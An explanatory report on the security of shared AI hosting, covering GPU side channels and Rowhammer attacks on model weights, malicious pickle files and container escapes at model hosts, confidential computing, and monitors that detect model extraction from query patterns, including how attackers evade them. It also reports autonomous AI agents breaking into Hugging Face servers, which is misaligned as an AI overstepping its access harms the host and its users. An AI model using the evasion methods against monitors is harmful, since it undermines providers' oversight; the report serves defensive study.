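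In 2018 Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed that this kind of spying was practical on Nvidia GPUs. Their program used performance counters, which record how heavily software uses each part of the chip so that developers can speed up their code. It could identify which website a person sharing the GPU had opened, and it could infer details of another program's neural network, such as the number of units in a layer. Those details reveal far less than the weights would, but they could help someone choose the right design for a copy. The researchers suggested limiting how often programs could read the counters, or how precise the readings were. Nvidia responded in 2019 with a driver setting that reserves the counters for administrators.

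Restricting the counters does not stop a program from timing itself. Later attacks have leaked model parameters and the contents of users' screens, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the known weaknesses of GPUs. Partitioning removes most, but not all, of the contention. In 2023 Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues found that MIG partitions still shared a circuit for looking up memory addresses, which two cooperating programs could use to pass messages between partitions.

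### Flipping bits in a neighbour's model

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Opening one row repeatedly in quick succession drains charge from the rows next to it. If this happens often enough before the chip refreshes them, a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This attack, called Rowhammer, had worked on ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an Nvidia GPU.

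Researchers attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also rent out. Nvidia does not publish how the GPU arranges its memory, so they worked out which addresses shared a bank (a block of rows) by timing the delays when two rows in the same bank competed. After testing each bank for about 30 hours, they had found eight bits across four banks that they could flip. The weakest flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row within one refresh period.

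The attacker and victim shared the GPU by time-slicing, and the victim's software used a memory manager that immediately reuses any memory another program releases. The attacker found a weak bit in their own memory, released the piece that contained it, waited for the victim's model to load there, and then hammered the neighbouring rows.

One flipped bit can ruin a model because of how computers store its weights. A 16-bit weight consists of a sign $s$, an exponent $E$ and a fraction $m$:

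$$v=(-1)^s\times 2^{E-15}\times\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to $E$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and outweighs everything else the layer calculates.

Lin and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers whose normal accuracy ranged from 56.7% to 80.3%. A single bit flip in the right place cut the accuracy of all five to about 0.1% or less. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, each targeting a different weight, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy. The position of the bit mattered a great deal. Two of the four flips they tried landed in the fraction instead of the exponent and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

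The attack did not work on a laptop GPU or on an A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory. MIG would also have prevented it, because tenants in separate partitions do not share a memory bank. On the A6000, the fix was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits that let the GPU repair any single flipped bit and detect two. ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

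Lin's group has since shown that ECC is not enough on this GPU. Memory chips try to stop Rowhammer by tracking which rows a program opens most often and refreshing the rows beside them. Earlier GPU attacks hid the rows that cause bit flips among decoys but opened both equally often, so many of the openings were wasted on decoys. The 2026 attack opens those rows several times as often as the decoys. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. At that density, two or three flips sometimes fell in the same block, which defeated the correction.

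With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues also used such errors to corrupt the table that tells the GPU where data is stored, and from there gained full control of the host. The attack took four days to prepare and under two minutes to carry out. They tested it with one user on the machine, so it shows how an ordinary user could become administrator but does not demonstrate theft from another tenant. The method caused no bit flips on the newer GPUs they tried, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type in Nvidia's main data-centre products. However, three of the four vulnerable models were rented from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on.

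### How a model file can contain a program

A model file should hold little more than numbers, but the common pickle format also stores instructions for rebuilding objects saved by a Python program. Those instructions can call any function, including one that opens a connection to an attacker's computer. A service that loads a customer's pickle file therefore runs the customer's code before it can check whether the file contains a real model.

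Wiz, a cloud security company, tested this in 2024 on Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can upload. Its researchers copied GPT-2, added code to its pickle file and asked the service for a prediction. The altered model answered normal questions as usual but ran messages containing a secret keyword as commands on Hugging Face's machine. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format.

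Safer formats such as Safetensors store a model's numbers without executable instructions, but they solve only part of the problem because some services run customers' code by design. Replicate, another model host, asks customers to upload a complete container, and the business-software company SAP lets customers run their own training programs on its AI Core service. The operators of these services have to assume that some of the code is hostile and rely on the isolation layers around it.

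### Getting out of the container

Wiz tested those layers on all three services. On Hugging Face, the container could reach an internal address that provides each machine in Amazon's cloud with its identity and credentials. With those credentials, the researchers could act as the machine within its cluster, a group of computers managed together, and read secrets that could have given them access to other customers' data. In a separate service for hosting applications, they could overwrite other customers' container images, the files from which containers start. Wiz recommended blocking containers from the internal address and requiring a password for the image store. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues.

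Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack on Replicate that researchers carried out from inside their own container. The container shared a network connection with a trusted program that collected work from a central queue, and the traffic was unencrypted. The researchers inserted commands into that connection, which was already logged in, and redirected a request from another of their own accounts to a server they controlled. This let them read the prompt and change the answer. The same method would have worked on any customer's requests.

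Replicate's engineers knew that the traffic needed encryption but thought the container's network isolation gave them time, according to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke). They had missed that the two containers shared a network. Replicate removed the containers' privileged network access within a day of speaking to Wiz, and later encrypted the traffic. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) shows how Wiz's researchers reached the same queue again by escaping from the container to the host and finding the queue's password there.

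The attack on SAP AI Core, described in Wiz's *SAPwned*, went furthest. It began in a container with almost no network access. SAP stopped customers from running programs as the administrator but allowed any other user ID, including the network filter's, which was exempt from the filter's restrictions. Using that ID, the researchers got past the filter and found internal services that required no password. Through one of these services, they could install software with full control of the cluster and read customers' files and the keys to customers' accounts on other clouds. They found a way around SAP's first fix, and SAP had fixed everything they reported by 15 May 2024.

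In each of these cases, the attackers got most of what they wanted from neighbouring services that trusted anything on the internal network. A flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, offered a more direct route to the host. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a privileged program on the host to set up the GPU. That program accepted settings from the container's image, including one that names a file of code to load first. An attacker only had to put a malicious file in the image and name it in that setting, and the host would run its code with full privileges.

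Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* shows that a three-line configuration file was enough to escape a container through a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, although some early versions were vulnerable only in one mode. Nvidia fixed it in July 2025, two months after Wiz reported it. Wiz advises providers to separate customers with at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine.

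Only researchers are known to have carried out the attacks described so far. Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had used its flaw, and Wiz reported that no customer data was compromised at SAP. The US cybersecurity agency's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) records no exploitation of the toolkit flaw, but the entry dates from three days after Nvidia announced it. For the GPU attacks, the absence of known victims is weaker evidence that no one has been attacked. As Sorensen and Khlaaf point out, nothing logs a program's reads of leftover GPU memory, so a victim would have little chance of noticing.

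### Flaws found in 2026

Researchers have started to find isolation flaws with the help of AI, including Copy Fail, which had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. A researcher at the security company Theori found it this way, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and the flaw lets an ordinary user rewrite those copies four bytes at a time. Containers share the host's kernel, and therefore these copies, so an attacker in one container can alter a program that the host later runs. Im's *Copy Fail* (2026) describes using this to take over a host from inside a container.

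Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to look for weaknesses in the Python software for Google's Vertex AI. Its report, *Pickle in the Middle*, describes how the software chose a storage folder when a customer uploaded a model without naming one. The software built a predictable name from the customer's project and region. If a folder with that name already existed, the software used it without checking who owned it.

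An attacker could therefore create the folder first and wait for a customer to upload a model. In Unit 42's test, the attacker's program replaced the model with a malicious pickle file 1.4 seconds after the upload, about a second before Google's service read the file. When the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran on Google's machines and obtained credentials that allowed it to read other models in the same Google-managed project. The attack only worked on customers who had not used the default folder in that region before. Google had fixed the flaw by 15 April 2026.

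Virtual machines have flaws too. Januscape, a flaw in the hypervisor built into Linux, had existed for 16 years when it became public in July 2026. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* explains that an attacker with full control of one virtual machine could take over the host and every other virtual machine on it, or crash them all. The attack required the host to allow nested virtualisation, which lets customers run virtual machines inside their own. The published demonstration only crashed the host, but Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* mentions reports of a full exploit. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* said at the time that nobody was known to have used it in a real attack.

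A model host suffered a real intrusion the same month. Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents belonged to OpenAI and ran their own code on 41 production servers. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with public models.

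### Confidential computing

The layers above depend on a trustworthy host. Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data even if an attacker, or the provider itself, controls the host. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so other software on the host can read only encrypted data.

The customer also needs proof that this protection is on. In a process called attestation, the processor calculates a short code from the software it has loaded, then signs the code and details of the hardware with the chip's secret key. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the code with the one they expected. They send their data, or the key that decrypts their model, only after both checks pass.

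Nvidia added support for this with its H100 GPU. Data stays encrypted between the processor and the GPU, and the GPU can produce its own signed report. The H100 blocks outside access to its memory, which sits in the same package as the chip, but does not encrypt it. Nvidia assigns each GPU in this mode to a single virtual machine, which also rules out attacks that depend on two tenants sharing GPU memory.

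The slowdown is small for language models. In 2024 tests on the H100, Zhu and colleagues found that most typical queries lost less than 7% of their speed, and that large models and long texts lost almost none. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved to and from the GPU, which affects large models less because they spend more of their time calculating. A task that constantly moved data in and out would slow down more.

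*TEE.fail*, a 2025 paper from Georgia Tech, showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat these protections. The researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same text, so they could work out which encrypted values stood for which real ones. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date, and could then run an unprotected GPU program that still passed Nvidia's checks.

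Memory bus interposition requires physical access to the server, so a fellow tenant can't do it over the internet, but the provider's staff could. A dishonest provider might need to extract a key from only one machine, because that key can sign false reports about other machines unless the customer checks which machine signed them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its design was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position, as it had with two similar attacks on older memory. Customers who choose confidential computing because they don't trust the provider therefore still have to trust whoever can open the server.

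### Dedicated hardware

Renting whole machines prevents leaks through leftover memory, contention and Rowhammer. If a program escapes its isolation, there is also no other tenant's data on the host for it to reach. Renting whole machines doesn't protect against the provider, and it may not help if the machine still trusts shared internal services like those Wiz used at SAP and Replicate.

| Threat | Partitioned GPU | Dedicated machine | Confidential virtual machine with its own GPU |
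|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's program on the same GPU | Mostly blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Another tenant takes over the host | Exposed | No other tenant on the host | Data in memory stays protected |
| Provider's staff using software | Exposed | Exposed | Mostly blocked |
| Someone who can open the server | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed to attacks like TEE.fail |
| Main cost | Idle partitions | Idle machines | Idle GPUs and a small slowdown |

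Idle time usually costs more than encryption. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour. If many customers share it and keep it busy 75% of the time, each hour of useful work costs $4. If one customer rents it and uses it 25% of the time, each useful hour costs $12. A 7% loss of speed from confidential computing raises that to about $12.90. A provider can keep a confidential GPU busy by running one model on it for many customers, but their queries then share serving software.

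## How can a provider recognise extraction from the pattern of queries?

A customer can copy a model by sending it ordinary queries. Isolation, which keeps tenants away from each other's data, does not prevent this. To catch such a customer, the provider has to examine the queries, which is known as query monitoring.

A single query is rarely enough to identify extraction. When an attacker maps a credit-scoring decision tree, each query looks like a loan application, and the attack becomes detectable only when the next application is identical except for the loan amount. Queries used to copy language models look even more ordinary. Published attacks have used sentences from Wikipedia, questions from a public reading test and questions about medicine, any of which could come from a student. Monitors therefore compare one customer's queries with each other, or check whether a traffic window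 (a batch of queries judged as a whole) differs from normal use.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a monitor that checks each customer's queries separately. The distances between random points in a box roughly follow a bell curve, and they expected the distances between an honest customer's queries to do the same. Many attacks make new queries by altering old ones by a fixed amount, so the distances between their queries may not follow that curve.

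For example, an attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017 lightens or darkens the pixels of an image by a tenth of the range from black to white. A handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so if they all change, the distance between the new image and the old one is $\sqrt{784 \times 0.1^2} = 2.8$. Hundreds of queries made this way produce a spike in the distribution of distances at or near 2.8 instead of a bell curve.

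For each query, PRADA notes the label the model returned and measures the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same label. To save work, it compares new queries only with a stored selection of old ones, which leaves out those that were very close to another. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic for the rest:

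$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar d$ is the mean distance, and the constants $a_i$ reflect where sorted values from a bell curve should fall. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and drops as the fit worsens. PRADA repeats the test after every new query and raises an alarm if $W$ falls below a threshold.

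Five distances are too few for PRADA, but they show how the statistic $W$ behaves. It is 0.999 for distances of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and 0.55 for four distances of 2.8 and one of 8.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and one of German traffic signs. The table shows how many queries the attacker had sent when PRADA raised an alarm.

| Attack | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.87 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.94 |
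|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues' search for the decision boundary | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Papernot and colleagues' fixed steps | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Larger steps in varied directions | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Changes of colour | Not tested | 550 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched to artificial queries. The boundary search took longest to detect because it began with 5,000 random inputs, which PRADA does not flag as suspicious.

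To measure false alarms, the researchers simulated 30 honest customers who each sent 6,000 images. They also simulated a self-driving car that sends 30 pictures of each road sign as it approaches. With the lower threshold on traffic signs, PRADA gave no false alarms but missed one attack. The higher threshold caught that attack and, without the car, gave false alarms in 0.1% of cases. The car caused many more, because its successive pictures resemble each other much as an attacker's do. A provider therefore has to choose the threshold for each service, and for some services no threshold may work well.

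An attacker who knows the method can add dummy queries that fill in the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as the attack itself uses. Papernot and colleagues' attack on the digit classifier would need 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries. Suitable dummies were also hard to make, and several simple recipes failed. But at Amazon's 2016 price, the disguise would raise the bill only from $0.16 to $1.59. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts, since PRADA examines each account separately.

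Two attacks covered earlier would probably evade PRADA without disguising their queries. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression took 41 queries on average, so it would usually finish before PRADA had enough distances to test. Knockoff Nets sends natural photographs, which have no fixed spacing. Juuti and colleagues did not test such attackers because they assumed an attacker would have few natural images.

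### Clusters of similar queries

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, flags an account when too many pairs of its queries are unusually similar. Its main component is an encoder, a network that converts each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Adversarial training, which exposes the encoder to deliberately misleading examples, is meant to keep small alterations from hiding the resemblance between two images. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the underlying idea as that extraction queries differ from innocent ones in how they resemble each other.

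SEAT's original results were strong. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), it flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts across 13 image datasets, and attackers who adapted to it needed between 3.8 and 16 times as many accounts. How much this raises an attacker's expenses depends on how hard accounts are to get.

The idea does not transfer easily to text. When Liu and colleagues applied SEAT's original procedure to language-model queries, it flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of innocent users, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. PRADA's original procedure flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of innocent users.

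An attacker's text queries can be unusually similar to each other or unusually varied. For example, an attacker who samples widely from Wikipedia may send queries that are less alike than those of honest customers, who all want film reviews classified. Liu and colleagues found that an adapted version of SEAT caught 33.9% of attack windows on average when it looked only for too much similarity, and 78.2% when it also looked for too little. The second version also raised more false alarms, flagging 13.0% of innocent windows compared with 7.0% for the first.

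### Estimating what a customer has learned

A provider can also estimate how well a customer could copy the model from the answers, whatever the style of the queries. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) does this for decision trees. Its monitor trains its own tree on each customer's queries and answers, as a copier would, and tests how well that tree classifies validation records from the model's owner.

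The test uses entropy, which measures how mixed a set of labels is. If a share $p_i$ of the records in a set $S$ has label $i$, the entropy is $H(S)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$. A tree $T$ divides the records among its leaves, with the subset $S_l$ reaching leaf $l$, and its information gain is the amount by which this reduces the entropy:

$$IG(S,T)=H(S)-\sum_{l}\frac{|S_l|}{|S|}H(S_l)$$

The monitor reports the gain of the customer's tree as a percentage of the real tree's gain, and warns the owner when that percentage passes a limit the owner has set.

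Suppose the validation set has eight loan applications, four approved and four refused, so its entropy is 1 bit. The real tree separates them perfectly and gains the full bit. After a few queries, the customer's tree has two leaves, each with three applications of one kind and one of the other. Its gain is 0.19 bits, or 19% of the real tree's. After more queries, it has one leaf with three approvals, one with three refusals and one with one of each. Its gain is now 0.75 bits, so the reported figure rises to 75%.

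Kesarwani and colleagues also proposed a version that needs less computation because it doesn't retrain any trees. For each leaf of the real tree, the monitor stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature among the queries that reached it. These limits form a box, and the monitor estimates the customer's progress from the share of each category's space that the boxes cover. This works only for numeric features, because a feature such as colour has no range to measure.

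Both versions can test whether several customers together know enough to copy the model. Checking every group quickly becomes impossible, since there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten customers from 1,000. The monitor therefore starts with the customer who has learned most and repeatedly adds whoever contributes most to the group's knowledge. Choosing ten customers from 1,000 this way takes fewer than 10,000 comparisons. This method may miss the group that knows most, but it catches some attackers whose individual accounts look harmless.

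Juuti and colleagues objected that this kind of monitor suits decision trees but not neural networks, and that nobody had measured its false alarms. An honest customer who uses the service heavily may explore much of the input space. The estimate of what a customer could have learned is useful for setting prices, but it gives little evidence of whether they intend to copy the model. For a large language model, training a separate copy for every customer would also be far too expensive.

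*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) estimates how much each account has learned about the model, using a measure from research on privacy-preserving training. As the estimate rises, the customer's computer has to solve harder puzzles before it can read an answer. The answers stay accurate, and an honest customer who is wrongly suspected loses computing time rather than their account.

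### Comparing a traffic window with past use

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a detector that checks only whether a window of queries resembles past innocent traffic. A ready-made language encoder turns each query into an embedding, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the embeddings of the new window with those of a reference window from the past.

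It measures the similarity of two embeddings $x$ and $y$ with a function called a kernel:

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Liu and colleagues averaged the results for four values of $\sigma$ so that the detector would not depend too heavily on any one. The difference between a reference window $X$ of $m$ queries and a new window $Y$ of $n$ queries is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which they estimated in squared form:

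$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each window, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If both windows contain the same sort of traffic, queries are about as similar between windows as within them, so the result is close to zero.

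For example, suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.40 to each other, a copier's queries have an average similarity of 0.50 to each other, and the average similarity between the two groups is 0.35. A window of ordinary traffic then scores $0.40+0.40-2\times0.40=0$, while a window containing only the copier's queries scores $0.40+0.50-2\times0.35=0.20$.

Mixing attack queries with innocent ones weakens the signal. If a share $\rho$ of the window comes from the copier, the expected score is $\rho^2$ times that of a pure attack window. The 0.20 in the example falls to 0.002 when a tenth of the queries are the copier's, and to 0.0005 when a twentieth are. The detector has to distinguish these scores from the chance differences between two innocent windows, which shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the window's size. In a test on five sets of traffic, when a twentieth of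 the queries were attacks, the detector caught 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows.

The provider can set the threshold without examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of windows from past innocent traffic and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. They then scored each new window against 20 reference windows and took the average, which smooths out much of the chance variation. Using 20 reference windows instead of one reduced the share of innocent windows wrongly flagged from 5.3%, about what the threshold implies, to 0.3%.

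### Results on 14 sets of traffic

Liu and colleagues paired attack queries with normal ones in 14 combinations and used windows of 1,500 queries. For each pair they tested 50 windows of only normal queries, 50 of only attack queries and 50 at each of several mixtures, then repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They also adapted six older methods to use the same embeddings and to set their thresholds from normal traffic alone. The table shows four of the seven detectors.

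| Detector | Innocent windows flagged | One-twentieth attack traffic caught | One-tenth caught | Pure attack traffic caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Adapted SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100.0% |
| Adapted PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, adjusted for that traffic's spread. It detected the most diluted attacks better than MMD did, but it also flagged about one in seven attack-free windows. MMD's low false-alarm rate depends partly on averaging over 20 reference windows. With only one reference window, its false-alarm rate would have been close to that of adapted PRADA, though it would still have detected far more attacks than adapted PRADA did.

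Detection rates varied widely around the 93.7% average. With one-tenth attack traffic, MMD caught nearly every window on 12 of the 14 pairs, but only 60.7% and 51.3% on the other two, where the attackers sent Wikipedia text to services that answer reading questions. With one-twentieth attack traffic, detection ranged from 4% on those two pairs to 100% on two others. The detector works best when a copier's queries are about different subjects from other users' queries.

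In most of the tests, the detector had the advantage that attack queries differed in subject from normal ones. In 12 pairs, the attack queries came from Wikipedia text, while the normal queries came from a narrow collection such as film reviews, news stories or reading questions. A run of encyclopaedia sentences would be unusual for a service that classifies film reviews, but a general chatbot receives every kind of text. Only one pair used real chatbot conversations as the normal queries. These were all related to medicine, and the attacker also asked medical questions. The detector raised no false alarms in that test. It caught every window when attack queries made up one-tenth of the traffic, but only 46.7% when they made up one-twentieth. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one subject and one attack.

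### Why most alarms can still be false

The rarity of attacks matters as much for a monitor as it did for membership inference. Suppose a provider examines 100,000 windows and 100 of them contain one-tenth attack traffic. The MMD detector should catch about 94 of the 100. It should also flag 0.3% of the other 99,900 windows, or about 300. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

$$\frac{94}{94+300}\approx 0.24$$

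| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94 | 300 | 24% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83 | 14,200 | 0.6% |
| Adapted PRADA | 25 | 7,300 | 0.3% |

Even if the MMD detector caught all 100 attacks, three-quarters of its alarms would still be false. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

The 0.3% rate is also uncertain because it is based on about six false alarms in 2,100 innocent windows, which the researchers drew from the same limited pools of queries. With another encoder, the rate was 1.7%, which would mean 1,700 false alarms in this example. A provider would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before relying on it.

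An alarm that is right one time in four may justify an investigation, but it is poor grounds for closing an account. The alarm also flags a whole window of queries without identifying which customer is responsible. If a window of 1,500 queries combines many customers' traffic and a tenth of it is an attack, someone still has to find the 150 attack queries among 1,350 innocent ones. Liu and colleagues recommend human review before any enforcement and a way for customers to appeal.

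A provider could wait for a second alarm from the same customer, but false alarms probably recur, because a customer with unusual work sends unusual queries every day. If false alarms were random, fewer than one innocent customer in 100,000 would trigger two in a row. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) points out that this kind of monitor detects a coordinated shift of topic, so a company that benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like one that is copying it.

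### Evasion and changes in normal use

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of choosing queries to evade their detector, using an attack on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One penalised queries that raised the MMD score, and the other picked queries close to normal traffic.

| Attacker's method | Caught at one-twentieth attack traffic | Caught at one-tenth or more | Accuracy of the copy |
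|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 100.0% | 76.4% |
| Penalty on the MMD score | 70.0% | 100.0% | 67.4% |
| Queries close to normal traffic | 78.0% | 100.0% | 67.1% |

Both made the copy much worse for a small reduction in risk. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so the attacker lost roughly a third of the copy's advantage over guessing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better, for instance by paraphrasing useful queries until they resemble normal ones.

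The attacker can also send the original queries more slowly without making the copy worse. At one-twentieth of the traffic, each window contains 75 of the attacker's queries, so collecting 10,000 answers takes about 133 windows. On the two hardest pairs, where the detector caught 4% of such windows, the provider would get about five alarms over the whole attack. At the average false positive rate, 133 windows without an attack would produce fewer than one alarm. The provider can use this difference as evidence only if it knows which windows belong together.

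Queries from a slow attack can also end up in the past traffic used as the reference for what is normal. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the reference traffic.

| Attack queries in the reference | Innocent windows flagged | One-twentieth attack traffic caught | One-tenth caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
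| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 10% of the reference is attack traffic, the detector treats that mixture as normal. It lets through every window with the same mixture and flags nearly all the benign ones. A provider would soon notice alarms on 94% of its windows. Contamination of 1% is more dangerous because it halves detection of the most diluted attacks without visibly raising false alarms.

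Normal use changes too. A new product, a school holiday or a large new customer can shift the subjects people ask about, and an old reference would then make legitimate traffic look suspicious. The provider can update the reference regularly, but frequent updates give someone copying the model slowly more chances to get their queries included in it. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a trusted core of past queries and checking each update against it. They did not measure how quickly real traffic drifts.

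### Can any monitor tell copying from honest use?

All these methods assume that a copier's queries differ from honest ones in some way a computer can detect. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that a copier can hide this difference for some models, if a widely used cryptographic assumption holds.

The assumption concerns a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret string of bits and reveals whether the sums of various selections of those bits are odd or even. With enough correct answers, anyone can solve equations to find the secret, much as an attacker copies a logistic regression. But if a small share of the answers are wrong at random, nobody knows how to solve large versions efficiently.

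Canetti and Karchmer used such puzzles to disguise queries. The copier combines each useful query with a mask built from a puzzle, so that the result looks like a random input. A monitor that could reliably tell the masked queries from random ones could also break the puzzle. The copier knows the secret behind the masks, so it can extract the useful information from the answers.

Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) applies this to query monitoring in general. It requires a monitor to let honest customers use the model freely and to stop anyone who tries to copy it. For models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, the paper proves that no efficient monitor can guarantee both if the noisy puzzle is hard enough. The result applies to PRADA and its successors, and to efficient monitors not yet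 invented.

The result rules out a guarantee, but monitoring can still be useful. Many copiers don't try to hide, and the proof does not provide a practical attack on a commercial language model. The disguised queries also resemble random inputs, which would stand out on a chatbot where honest customers write sentences. Karchmer extended the disguise to some other input patterns, but only for simpler models.

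Someone copying a language model can evade detection without cryptography, because they can learn from the answers to ordinary prompts. If their prompts have the same distribution as everyone else's, the expected MMD score is zero, and any test of the prompts alone flags copiers as often as it flags honest customers. Some copiers have come close to this by relaying real users' requests, as Anthropic reported in 2026. To detect them, a provider needs other evidence, such as payment details, request timing and links between accounts.

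## How well has monitoring worked against real copying campaigns?

Providers have caught real copying campaigns mostly by examining the accounts involved. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access.

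The wording of the prompts provided some of the evidence. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any consultant might send such a prompt, but the requests became suspicious when variations aimed at the same narrow skill arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Most of the other signals came from the accounts and their connections. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in synchronised patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical details attached to each query, to identify particular DeepSeek researchers, and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared network addresses and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's published product plans. In some cases, other firms told Anthropic they had seen the same behaviour on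 their own services.

The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. A programmer working with a coding agent could send that many requests in a few days, so a limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many legitimate customers. A copier could also get around the limit by using more accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

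Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting data for a model it had not yet released. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a smaller case that month, in which an attacker sent over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of a summary. The prompts told Gemini to think in the language of the user's question, and they covered so many subjects that Google suspected an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but does not say how much the attacker obtained first. Google also traced extraction attempts to companies and researchers around the world, so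 the practice is not confined to China.

### What happened after the February bans

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by the three companies it had already named, and by Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

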